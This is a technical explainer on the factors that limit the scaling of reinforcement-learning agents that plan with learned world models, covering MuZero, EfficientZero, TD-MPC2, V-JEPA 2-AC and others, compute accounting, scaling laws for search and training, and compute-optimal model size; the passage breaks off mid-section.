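# What limits the scaling of agents that plan with learned world models

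## Agents that plan with learned world models, and the question of scaling them

An agent that plans with a learned world model is an AI system that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes with a model learned from experience. A conventional chess program also looks ahead, but its programmers supply the rules of the game. In a learned agent, a neural network called the world model replaces those rules. It takes a description of the current situation and a candidate action, and predicts the next observation or internal state, and often the reward. The agent can use the model to compare actions before taking one in the environment, or it can practise in the model.

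The approach belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward after its actions and learns to maximize the sum of future rewards. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ just below 1, so later rewards count for slightly less. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), defines a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics, meaning that the agent can return to the same state as often as it likes and try a different action. A model-free agent has to continue from the state that followed its last action.

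The phrase "world model" also has looser uses. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that minds reason with small-scale models of reality, and finds the term now applied to video generators, physics simulators and robot controllers. A video generator can produce flawless footage of a city but fail to keep the city consistent once someone tries to drive through it. Planning needs predictions that depend on the action and are right about whatever affects the reward, however they look.

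### The parts of the agent

The standard example of an agent that plans with a learned world model is MuZero, a DeepMind system described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with a perfect simulator of each board game. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

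MuZero consists of three learned functions. The representation function $h$ compresses recent observations into a latent state $s^0$, an internal description of the situation. In Atari its input is the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action and returns the predicted reward and the next latent state:

$$r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

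Because $g$ accepts its own output as input, the agent can chain predictions any number of steps ahead without observing another screen. The prediction function $f$ takes any latent state and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action without search, and a value, which estimates the total future reward from that state.

MuZero's latent state only has to support good predictions of reward, policy and value. It doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, so the network need not model scenery that has no effect on the score. But the world model therefore learns from only a few numbers per step, which turned out to be a weakness when data was scarce.

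### One decision, step by step

With the full set of 18 joystick actions, an Atari game has 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, possible sequences of five actions. MuZero runs 50 simulations per decision in Atari, so it can explore only a small fraction of them. It selects which ones to explore using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which uses the policy and the value function to guide the growth of a tree of possible action sequences.

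The root of the tree is the latent state of the current screen. Each simulation starts there and walks down the tree, choosing at every node the action with the highest score under this rule:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

$Q_a$ is the average result of earlier simulations through action $a$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P_a$ is the probability the policy assigns to $a$, $n_a$ is the number of visits to $a$, and $n$ is the total number of visits to all actions at that node. The factor $c$ grows very slowly with $n$. With the constants Schrittwieser and colleagues chose, it stays close to 1.25 in a small search.

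For example, suppose a node has two actions, and the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.8 and "right" 0.2. After ten visits, left has had eight with an average result of 0.5, and right has had two with an average of 0.6. The rule scores left at about 0.85 and right at about 0.86, so the next simulation goes right. The policy's preference led to most of the visits going left, but right's higher average and fewer visits now outweigh it.

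When the walk reaches an action that the tree does not yet contain, MuZero calls the dynamics function once to get the new latent state and its reward, and the prediction function once to get that state's policy and value. It then passes the result back up the path and updates the averages. If the path ran through three actions with predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the value at the end was 10, then with MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997 the first action receives a result of

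$$0 + 0 + 0.997^2 \times 1 + 0.997^3 \times 10 \approx 10.9$$

The value function contributes 9.9 of that total. The search examines three steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything beyond them. The rollout horizon is the number of steps that the agent simulates. The task horizon is the time between an action and its consequences for the reward, and it may be far longer. A value function lets an agent with a short rollout horizon act sensibly on a task with a long horizon, provided that the estimate is right.

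After the last simulation, MuZero samples its move in proportion to how often the search took each action at the root. A setting favours the most visited action more strongly as training goes on. The environment then returns a new screen and a reward, and the process repeats. In board games, MuZero runs 800 simulations per move instead of 50.

### Training on the results of search

MuZero also stores the visit counts as a distribution over actions and trains the policy to reproduce it. This distribution is usually better than the policy's own, because the search starts from the policy's suggestions and then checks them against predicted outcomes. After training, searches in similar situations start from better suggestions and so produce better targets.

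In detail, MuZero draws a stretch of stored play, encodes its first observation, and runs the dynamics function forward for five steps along the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets. The predicted reward should match the observed reward. The predicted policy should match the search's visit distribution. The predicted value should match a target $z_t$ that adds up the next $n$ observed rewards $u$ and then relies on the value $\nu$ that the search computed at the end of them:

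$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

In board games, the final result replaces this sum. Gradient descent trains all three functions together. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, also repeats the search on old games with the newest network, which gives fresh targets without new play.

EfficientZero, which set off the debate about scaling, is MuZero Reanalyze with three changes. Ye, Liu and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn an Atari game from two hours of play, and found that MuZero did poorly with so little play (*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, 2021).

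EfficientZero's most important change gives the world model a richer training signal. After the agent acts, the representation function encodes the next screen, and EfficientZero trains the model to make this encoding agree with the latent state that the dynamics function predicted. Each step therefore supplies hundreds of numbers to learn from. When Ye and colleagues removed this consistency term, the agent's mean score across 26 games fell from 194% of the human level to 88%.

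The next change is that EfficientZero predicts the sum of rewards over a stretch of steps, without predicting exactly when each reward arrives. In Pong, for example, it is easy to foresee that a motionless player will lose the point, but hard to foresee the exact frame in which this will happen. The last change deals with stale data. The older a stored game is, the fewer of its recorded rewards EfficientZero uses in the value target, and it estimates the rest by running a new search with the current network.

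With these changes the median score was 109.0% of the human level (116.0% in the conference version of Ye and colleagues' paper), on a scale where 0% is random play. The agent that prompted the question of scaling had a very small network, scaled down from MuZero's. Ye and colleagues cut the dynamics function from 16 residual blocks, the repeating units of such networks, to one, and saw no loss of ability from the smaller size when data was limited.

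### Three ways of using a world model

MuZero and EfficientZero use a kind of tree search that suits problems with a short list of possible actions. A robot arm has no such list, because each joint can take any torque within a range. Ye and colleagues handled simulated robots by dividing each action dimension into five bins, and used only three tasks with few dimensions to limit the number of combinations. For a body with 39 action dimensions, the same method would give 5³⁹ actions, more than 10²⁷. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) explains that MuZero requires more computation in large action spaces because the number of simulations grows.

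Model predictive control (MPC) does not need the list. The agent plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, observes what happened, and plans again. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) does this in a latent space. Its agent has an encoder, a dynamics function, a reward predictor, a value function and a policy. These are almost the same components as MuZero's, but the search is different. TD-MPC2 samples many action sequences of length $H$ from a bell-shaped distribution and adds some from the policy. It runs each sequence through the dynamics function and scores it by the predicted rewards plus the value of the last state. It then shifts the distribution towards the sequences that scored well. After a fixed number of rounds, it carries out the first action and starts planning the next decision from the old plan, moved forward by one step.

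An $H$-step plan on its own is only locally optimal because it ignores everything after step $H$. TD-MPC2 and MuZero use a learned value function to account for what comes later. V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-control model from Meta, does MPC in a latent space like TD-MPC2, but without a learned value function or policy. It searches for actions whose predicted latent state is close to that of a goal image. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term "model-based reinforcement learning" for agents that also learn a policy or value function covering all situations, so by their definitions V-JEPA 2-AC only does planning over a learned model.

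The Dreamer agents moved planning from decision time to training. Hansen and colleagues describe DreamerV3 as improving a model-free policy on rollouts from a learned generative model of the environment. In this process, called imagination training, the policy starts from situations the agent has actually encountered and acts for a number of steps inside the world model. The predicted rewards and values determine how the policy should change. In the real environment, the agent runs the encoder and policy once to choose each action, without search.

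These designs differ in where they use computation. A MuZero decision in Go takes 800 calls to the dynamics function, and a TD-MPC2 decision takes one call for every step of every sampled sequence in every round. Dreamer uses most of its computation during training and needs little to act. Enlarging the world model therefore adds much more computation per decision in MuZero and TD-MPC2 than in Dreamer, whose policy can stay small while the model grows.

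### What a scaling law measures

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that links an agent's performance or prediction error to its size, its data or its computing budget. The budget is usually a count of floating-point operations, or FLOPs. For a network in which every parameter does its work once per training example, a standard approximation is

$$C = 6ND$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of examples. The 6 comes from simple bookkeeping. On the way forward through the network each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations, and computing the corrections on the way back costs about twice as much again. A network with 10 million parameters and a billion examples needs about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The same budget would also train a network ten times larger on a tenth of the data. The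 split that gives the best result for a fixed $C$ is the compute-optimal one.

The formula comes from work on language models and fits planning agents loosely. EfficientZero's dynamics function applies its filters across a 6 × 6 grid, so each filter weight is used about 36 times per call. The formula also omits search. At two operations per parameter, 50 simulations with a dense network of $N$ parameters would take about $100N$ operations for a single decision, compared with $6N$ for training on a single example.

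A power law has the form $y = a x^b$. The exponent $b$ sets how fast $y$ changes as $x$ grows, and the coefficient $a$ sets the overall level. The distinction matters when someone proposes an improved design, because a better coefficient and a better exponent can look alike in a small experiment. Take three invented agents whose error falls with compute $x$, measured in multiples of a first small run:

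| Compute | Agent A: $4x^{-0.1}$ | Agent B: $2x^{-0.1}$ | Agent C: $4x^{-0.2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Agent B has half of A's coefficient, so its error is half of A's at every scale, and A needs 1,024 times as much compute to match any given result of B's. Agent C does no better than A in the first run and worse than B until the budget has grown a thousandfold, then leads by a widening margin. A test at a single size cannot show whether an agent has a lower coefficient, like B, or improves faster with scale, like C.

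The choice of $y$ also matters, because prediction error can keep falling for a long time, whereas game scores often hit a ceiling. The maximum score in Pong is 21, and EfficientZero already averaged 20.1 after its two hours. Larger agents also do not always perform better. Hansen and colleagues report that simply enlarging the model and dataset of TD-MPC, the forerunner of TD-MPC2, often made the agent worse.

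### The question as it stood in 2021

Soon after EfficientZero appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, posted a list of questions titled *Misc questions about EfficientZero*. In it, he asked what would happen if someone scaled the system up by orders of magnitude in every way, and whether the result would eventually be a general, goal-pursuing AI. He offered his own guesses but warned that he was probably wrong.

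He saw "no obstacle" to scaling. The open questions, he thought, were how much bigger the network would have to be, how much longer it would have to train, and perhaps what sort of data it would need. With enough size, training and data, he thought the design would probably keep improving until it reached superintelligence. He added that the same is probably true of many architectures and means little in practice, because the computer required could be far larger than any that exists.

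If many designs would succeed with unlimited resources, EfficientZero's success under those conditions is no reason to prefer it. The useful question is how quickly its resource needs grow, and nobody in the discussion had measurements of that. Even EfficientZero's size was uncertain. Kokotajlo guessed about 100 million parameters, while another participant estimated between one and ten million from the layer sizes in the paper's appendix.

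That participant also objected that EfficientZero combines a network just large enough for one Atari game with an enormous amount of search, using what the participant estimated to be more than 10⁸ times as much computation as running the game itself. People do not explicitly explore huge trees of possibilities, the participant argued, and such search scales badly as the world grows more complex. This does not contradict Kokotajlo, who had already allowed that the quantities might be out of reach. In power-law terms, the objection is about the exponent. If the resources needed for search grow steeply enough with the complexity of the environment, a more efficient network or a faster chip changes only the coefficient.

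A different objection came up in the comments on Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay arguing that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that advanced AI will be hard to build. One commenter called planning one time step at a time a kind of brute force and doubted that it would scale to common sense about the real world. The commenter's example was a person who decides to go out and buy cucumbers, and so settles on millions of muscle movements without considering any of them. More compute would not resolve this objection if each extra step of prediction added only a fraction of a second of foresight. The objection would no longer hold if a value function could reliably estimate the outcome of the steps that the agent never simulates.

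## Compute: what search costs and what it buys

A planning agent uses compute for search both during training, to generate the games and policy targets it learns from, and afterwards, to choose each action. The best measurements of the compute used in training come from AlphaZero-style agents on small board games, where training takes so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of agents. These agents search with the exact rules, so their results show how much compute search takes and how much it improves play when the model is never wrong. A MuZero-style agent also has to run its learned dynamics function in every simulation, and the function's predictions are sometimes wrong.

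### Search during training

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, count the compute of self-play as

$$C = S \cdot T \cdot F \cdot D$$

$S$ is the number of optimization steps, each of which updates the network on one batch of stored positions. $D$ is the number of new positions the agent generates before each step. The agent runs $T$ simulations to choose a move in a position, and each simulation requires one forward pass of the network, which takes $F$ operations.

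The formula leaves out the compute for training updates, which is all that the language-model formula $6ND$ counts. Neumann and Gros could ignore it because their agents ran about 2,000 forward passes for each backward pass. This ratio follows from their settings. The store holds 65,536 positions and each one stays for ten optimization steps, so every step needs about 6,550 new positions. Generating them at 300 simulations each takes nearly 2 million forward passes, but the step trains on a batch of only 1,024 positions.

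In general, the ratio is the number of simulations per position divided by the number of times the agent trains on that position. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) describes training a chess player from random weights in 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards. The run produced 209 million positions at roughly 500 simulations each, or about 100 billion simulations, and trained on each position about four times. That gives about 125 simulations per training example. If each simulation calls the network once, and a training example takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes, search took about 40 times as much arithmetic as learning. The $6ND$ formula would have left out about 98% of the total.

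An agent with little data trains on each position many more times, which lowers the ratio of search to training unless the agent also repeats its searches, as MuZero Reanalyze does.

### What training compute buys in board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The rules are the same at every board size, so Jones could vary both the problem's difficulty and the agent's size. He trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He then played 2,800 snapshots of these agents against each other, with 1,024 games per pair and a search tree of 64 nodes per move.

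The results are in Elo, the rating system of chess. A player rated $d$ points above its opponent has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For each board size, Jones plotted the highest Elo that any agent reached with a given amount of training compute. Between random and perfect play, this frontier rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three.

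Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. Over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, that is a factor of almost 120,000. Jones could predict the frontiers of larger boards from those of smaller ones, and the predictions improved with more small boards in the fit.

These numbers bear on the 2021 objection that search scales badly as the world grows more complex. Compute grows exponentially with board width, but far more slowly than the number of positions. Each cell can be empty, black or white, and a 9×9 board has 17 more cells than an 8×8 board, which multiplies the possible arrangements by $3^{17}$, or about 130 million. The agent needs only 7 times the compute because its policy and value function carry over between similar positions, and its search can skip almost all positions.

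A baseline for the 500 Elo is a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of language-model agents, reports that this kind of independent sampling gains 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. Hex agents therefore gained slightly more from compute than they would have from independent sampling.

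Neumann and Gros ran a similar experiment on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players end every turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They varied the width of the network from 4 to 256 neurons, trained every configuration six times, and rated 1,326 agents on Connect Four and 714 on Pentago. They also converted Elo into a playing strength $\gamma$, with Elo $= 400 \log_{10} \gamma$. A straight line in Elo against the logarithm of compute then becomes a power law in $\gamma$, and its exponent is the Elo gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400.

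With ample training, strength grew with the number of parameters as $N^{0.88}$. With the best network size for each budget, it grew with compute as $C^{0.55}$. These exponents correspond to about 350 Elo per tenfold parameters and 220 Elo per tenfold compute, and the two games agreed to within 0.01. Since both laws must hold for the best network at each budget, its size follows from them:

$$N_{opt} \propto C^{\,0.55/0.88} \approx C^{0.62}$$

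With ten times the compute, the network should thus be about 4.2 times larger and train on about 2.4 times as many positions. By this rule, the networks of AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero were up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this extrapolation because they used simple fully connected networks on small games, and because a small network runs each simulation faster, which helps when play is timed.

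Both studies fixed the amount of search during training, Jones at 64 nodes and Neumann and Gros at 300 simulations, so the exponents describe only the gains from larger networks and longer training.

### Where the laws break

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained the same kind of agent on two other games, checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds. In both, Elo rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings.

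The explanation starts from how often each position occurs. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of a position falls as a power law of its rank, a pattern called Zipf's law that also appears in word frequencies. The agents predict the value of common positions most accurately, and larger networks extend this accuracy to rarer ones. In games where players add pieces to an empty board, the common positions are openings, which matter most. In checkers and Oware, pieces leave the board, so many different games reach the same few nearly empty endings, which become some of the most common positions.

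Larger Oware networks predicted endings better but openings worse. The largest one learned to predict openings early in training, then lost much of that accuracy. Neumann and Gros suggest that the value of an opening keeps shifting as the agent improves, whereas the outcome of an ending is already settled, so the network retains what it learned about endings. The extra capacity then goes to positions where even an unguided search would find the right move. This explanation is still a hypothesis. Removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in checkers.

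Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extended the method to single-player games. They had pairs of agents play the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win, which gives an Elo rating without a real opponent. In the shooting game Starpilot and the survival game Craftax, the best agents gained 241 and 224 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. The best network size, measured as compute per frame, grew as $C^{0.44}$ and $C^{0.43}$. Laws fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs predicted the result of a run 100 times larger, though the prediction was about 80 Elo too high.

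In Craftax, the trend also reversed temporarily. A larger network led a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, fell behind it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and led again by 10¹⁵. In between, the agents learned to find the entrance to the next level and stopped fighting enemies. Zheng and colleagues think the network could reuse the capacity it had needed for fighting, so for a while extra experience helped more than extra parameters.

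Their agents act without planning, and their formula for total compute multiplies the compute per frame by the number of frames. They point out that an agent with a world model would need further terms for its planning steps, and leave that to future work.

### Exchanging training for search

A trained agent can use more search, or less, than it did during training. Jones tested this on the 9×9 board by giving trained agents search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. For each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one node.

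Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. He suggests that the key difference is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it across all of them. But an agent has to search again for every move, whereas the effect of training lasts, so whether more training saves compute overall depends on how much the agent will be used. Training with ten times as much compute adds nine times the original amount and removes fourteen-fifteenths of all later search. This reduces the total if the agent would otherwise have used more than about ten times its original training compute on search over its lifetime. A chess engine with millions of users passes that threshold, but a research prototype may not.

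An agent that trains for longer can move most of the work of search into its network, and then act with little or no search. This trade of training for search also weakens the argument that planning agents can't resemble people because people don't explore huge trees.

Search can't replace training indefinitely, because its returns diminish. Braun measured the finished chess player against the engine Stockfish 13 at five search budgets:

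| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Up to 1,000 searches, a tenfold increase gained more than the 400 Elo of independent sampling. Beyond 1,000, it gained less than half as much. Part of the slowdown may come from parallel processing, because at the two largest budgets the program explores 4 or 16 branches at once and has to choose some before the others have been evaluated. Other game-playing agents also improve with search after training. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained in two different ways won more often as the number of simulations rose from 0 to 800.

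More search also failed to make up for a weaker network. Braun trained a copy of the chess player with 13.4 times fewer parameters to imitate the original's search results. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached 2,873 Elo, about 240 below the original with 10,000. In theory, the smaller network needed so much less computation per search that it should have been able to run the extra searches. In a test with a similar copy, the small network needed 850 searches to match the large one with 64, which took about the same amount of arithmetic. But it completed only 186 searches in the time the large network took for 64, because handling the tree and moving data also take time. Counting FLOPs can therefore make small models look better for planning than they are.

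### The cost of one action

For a planner that samples and refines action sequences, as TD-MPC2's does, the number of forward passes behind one decision is

$$n \times R \times H \times p$$

where $n$ is the number of sequences sampled in each round, $R$ the number of rounds, $H$ the rollout horizon, and $p$ the number of passes the model needs to predict one step. Multiplying by $F$ gives the operations. The first three factors belong to the planner and the last belongs to the world model. For most networks $p$ is 1. It is larger for diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps.

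Meta's researchers timed V-JEPA 2-AC against Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had adapted to respond to a robot's actions. Both models controlled the same kind of real robot arm, using one consumer graphics card. Both planned one step ahead and refined their samples over 10 rounds. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action with 800 samples in each round, and Cosmos took 4 minutes with 80. The cost of one imagined rollout follows:

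$$\text{V-JEPA 2-AC:}\quad \frac{16\ \text{s}}{800 \times 10 \times 1} = 2\ \text{ms} \qquad\qquad \text{Cosmos:}\quad \frac{240\ \text{s}}{80 \times 10 \times 1} = 300\ \text{ms}$$

Planning with Cosmos takes 15 times as long in total as planning with V-JEPA 2-AC, but 150 times as long per rollout. Model size explains part of the per-rollout gap. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters, about 23 times as many as the roughly 300 million in the part of V-JEPA 2-AC that runs in every rollout. The remaining factor of about 6 comes from all the other differences, including the repeated passes that diffusion requires.

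V-JEPA 2-AC, the faster model, also controlled the robot at least as well as Cosmos on every task. It successfully picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials, while Cosmos never succeeded. That task takes 18 planned actions, which require about 5 minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

Even 16 seconds per action is slow. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from video at four frames a second, so each action corresponds to a quarter of a second of movement in its training data, and planning that action takes 64 times as long. Planning five steps ahead with the same number of samples would take five times as long, and random sampling also becomes less effective as action sequences get longer.

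An, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *WA-JEPA*, timed two more world models on PushT, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. LeWM has 18 million parameters and summarizes each image compactly. DINO-WM predicts a detailed grid of image features. Dividing all four planning times by the number of sequences gives:

| World model | Task | Sequences per plan | Time per plan | Time per sequence |
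|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Simulated pushing | 9,000 | 1.05 s | 0.12 ms |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Robot arm | 8,000 | 16 s | 2 ms |
| DINO-WM | Simulated pushing | 9,000 | 99 s | 11 ms |
| Cosmos | Robot arm | 800 | 240 s | 300 ms |

Only rows for the same task are directly comparable, because the hardware differs between the two tasks and a plan for the pushing task covers 25 small commands instead of one arm movement. On the pushing task, DINO-WM used about 400 times as much arithmetic as LeWM for the same search. How a model represents the scene can therefore affect the amount of computation needed for planning more than any planner setting does.

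### Planning with less search

Many planners also search more than they need to. An and colleagues reran LeWM on PushT with different amounts of search. With 300 sequences per round, 1, 3, 10 and 30 rounds gave success rates of 14%, 58%, 94% and 94%. Going from 10 to 30 rounds tripled the planning time, from 0.35 to 1.05 seconds, without raising the success rate. Splitting a single round of 300 sequences into three rounds of 100 raised the success rate from 14% to 58%, because each round can build on the best sequences of the one before.

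Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, turned this observation into a procedure for choosing a planning budget. They measure the budget as the number of sequences scored per plan, $n \times R$, which for most of their planners is 300 × 30 = 9,000. They run the agent on the same episodes with a small budget and with the full one, then compare the outcomes episode by episode. They accept the small budget once they are 95% sure that it lowers the success rate by no more than 2 percentage points, and otherwise try a larger one.

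Across 16 pairs of world model and task, the procedure selected 30% of the full search budget on average. In 14 of the 16 pairs, success on new episodes stayed within 2 points of the full search or exceeded it, and the largest loss was 6 points. But the selected budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80%, so no single reduced budget would have worked for every pair. The procedure also needs up to 100 trial episodes for each new task, and it sets one budget for the whole task instead of adjusting it to each situation.

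Some planners waste computation by encoding the current image and the goal image again in every round, although neither changes until the agent acts. In tests by Li and colleagues, encoding them once and reusing the result made planning up to 2.45 times faster without changing the outcome of any episode.

INTACT, a world model whose planner starts from sequences suggested by a learned policy, needed the smallest budgets. On three of its four tasks, one round of 300 sequences was enough. Averaged over four tasks, INTACT needed 9% of the full budget, while LeWM, which starts from random sequences, needed 43%. The two models differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with Jones's finding in Hex that training can substitute for search.

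WA-JEPA goes further and samples no alternatives. A network produces one plan of 25 commands, and the world model predicts where it would lead. The system compares that prediction with the goal image, and a learned correction adjusts the plan. It repeats the correction three times and then acts. On three simulated tasks, this used 1.9% to 5.6% of the FLOPs of LeWM's search. It matched or beat LeWM's success rate, succeeding in 96% of cases on PushT and in every case on the other two tasks. Planning took about 32 milliseconds, up to 33 times faster than LeWM.

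Those ratios somewhat overstate WA-JEPA's speed advantage, because LeWM is just as successful on PushT with 10 rounds of search as with its default 30. WA-JEPA is 11 times faster than the 10-round version. Much of WA-JEPA's success also comes from the demonstrations it learns from. A version that only imitated them, with no world model, solved 84% of the PushT cases. On the other two tasks, the full system's first proposal succeeded every time, before any correction. In these tests, the world model was worth its extra computation only on PushT, the hardest task.

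*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) compared four ways of planning with the same world model on 16 PushT scenes. LePlanner, a learned planner with 6.8 million parameters, solved all 16 with a total planning time of 5.7 seconds. A search that follows the gradient of the predicted score solved 7 in 218 seconds, nearly forty times as long, and a sampling search solved 2 in 49 seconds. The sampling search had a smaller budget than LeWM's published planner, and Chen could not rule out that LePlanner had seen some of the scenes in training.

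### When more planning hurts

In Braun's chess experiments, where the rules are exact, every increase in search raised the player's rating. With a learned model, more search can make the agent succeed less often. Chen replayed the first ten commands of an episode, refined the next plan for 4, 8 or 12 rounds, and used 8 rounds for every plan after that. The agent succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 rounds, 8 with 8 rounds and 7 with 12 rounds, and no case that failed with fewer rounds succeeded with more.

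All the changes came from a single scene, so the experiment shows how more search can produce a worse plan, but not how often it does. With 4 rounds of search, the chosen plan had a predicted cost of 19.7, and the agent went on to solve the task. With 12 rounds, the search found a plan with a lower predicted cost of 10.3, but the agent failed.

Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence. On Reacher, a task where a simulated arm must reach a target, INTACT succeeded in 85 of 100 episodes with the full search and in all 100 with one-thirtieth as much search. The difference is too large to be due to chance. The learned policy's suggestions were already good here, and further refinement moved the agent away from them.

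A planner looks for the sequence with the best predicted score. The more sequences it tries, the more likely it is to find one whose score is good only because the prediction is wrong. Chen lists this as one possible cause, along with a poor measure of distance to the goal and the effect of later decisions, but did not separate the three. More compute for search helps only while the model's scores are accurate enough to separate good plans from bad ones, and beyond that point it makes the agent slightly worse.

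### Would a model of the real world need to be 10⁸ times larger?

The participant in the 2021 discussion who criticized EfficientZero's heavy search also estimated that a good approximate model of the real world would have to be about 10⁸ times larger than EfficientZero's. The participant reasoned that an Atari console has enough computing power to run an Atari game, that a modern graphics card, about 10⁸ times as powerful, has enough to produce images that look real, and that the learned model has to grow by the same factor.

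The hardware ratio is about right. The Atari 2600's processor ran at 1.2 million cycles a second, and a good graphics card in 2021 performed between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations a second. If EfficientZero has 1 to 10 million parameters, as the participant guessed, the real-world model would have 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

Such a model would be enormous, but using it to make a single decision would still be feasible. Fifty simulations with a dense network of that size would take 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations, or 10 to 100 seconds on one current data-centre chip, if the network could fit in its memory. V-JEPA 2-AC already takes 16 seconds per decision on a much weaker card. Searching a billion positions for training, about five times as many as in Braun's chess run, would take 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, which is in the range of large language-model training runs. It is unclear whether a billion positions would be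 anywhere near enough to train so large a network.

The compute needed to simulate an environment can overstate or understate what planning requires, so the weakest assumption is that it determines the size of the model an agent needs. LeWM and DINO-WM model the same pushing task with a 400-fold difference in arithmetic, so the environment does not fix the amount of compute. In Hex, the simulator's compute understates what planning requires. Simulating a 9×9 game takes barely more compute than simulating an 8×8 game, but learning to play perfectly takes 7 times as much compute on the larger board.

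The estimate also assumes that the model has to reproduce what a camera would see. But MuZero showed in 2019 that a planning model can leave out whatever does not affect the reward. V-JEPA 2-AC applies the idea to real camera images. With its image encoder it has about 1.3 billion parameters, 130 to 1,300 times EfficientZero's estimated size, and it outperformed a video generator several times larger. Dreamer 4, which learned to model the video game Minecraft, runs its world model in real time on one GPU.

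None of these systems models the real world in general. V-JEPA 2-AC moves one type of arm over a table, a few centimetres at a time, and needs a picture of each intermediate goal to pick up a cup and put it down. Its size is evidence that some useful planning from real images needs a model hundreds of times larger than EfficientZero's, rather than a hundred million times larger. Nobody has measured how the required size grows as the model has to handle a wider range of situations.

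The participant's other figure, that EfficientZero's planning takes more than 10⁸ times as much compute as running the game, includes learning as well as search, because it compares the console with the four GPUs that trained the agent. The search portion is also not fixed by the design, since Li and colleagues cut it by 70% on average, and WA-JEPA by more than 94%, with little or no loss of success.

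The assumption about realistic images could also make the estimate too low. A graphics card can draw a convincing street without predicting what the people in it will do next, but an agent would have to predict this for many real tasks.

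## How large a world model should be for a given compute budget

The size exponents for board games were based on playing strength, so the best network for a budget was the one that won most often. A world model does not choose moves by itself, so researchers usually judge it by its prediction loss, which measures how far its predictions are from what happened. A model that is too small cannot capture the environment's dynamics however long it trains, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough experience. A compute-optimal law gives the best size between these extremes and how fast that size grows with the budget.

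### Fitting a compute-optimal law

To find such a law, researchers train a family of models that differ only in size and record each model's loss as training proceeds. On a plot of loss against compute used, a small model's curve drops early and then flattens. A larger model's curve drops later, because each training step uses more compute, but it ends lower. The curves cross, and the lowest point at each budget forms part of the compute-optimal frontier. The model on the frontier at budget $C$ has the best size, $N_{opt}$, and the number of examples it has processed by then is the best data volume, $D_{opt}$.

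On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, and its slope is the exponent. For one kind of world model, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, found a best size of 27 million parameters at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 110 million at 10¹⁹. The slope between those two points is

$$\log_{10}\frac{110}{27} \approx 0.61$$

and their line through the whole frontier has a slope of 0.62.

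This method requires training each model until a larger one overtakes it. Where that costs too much, researchers fit a formula to all the training curves instead:

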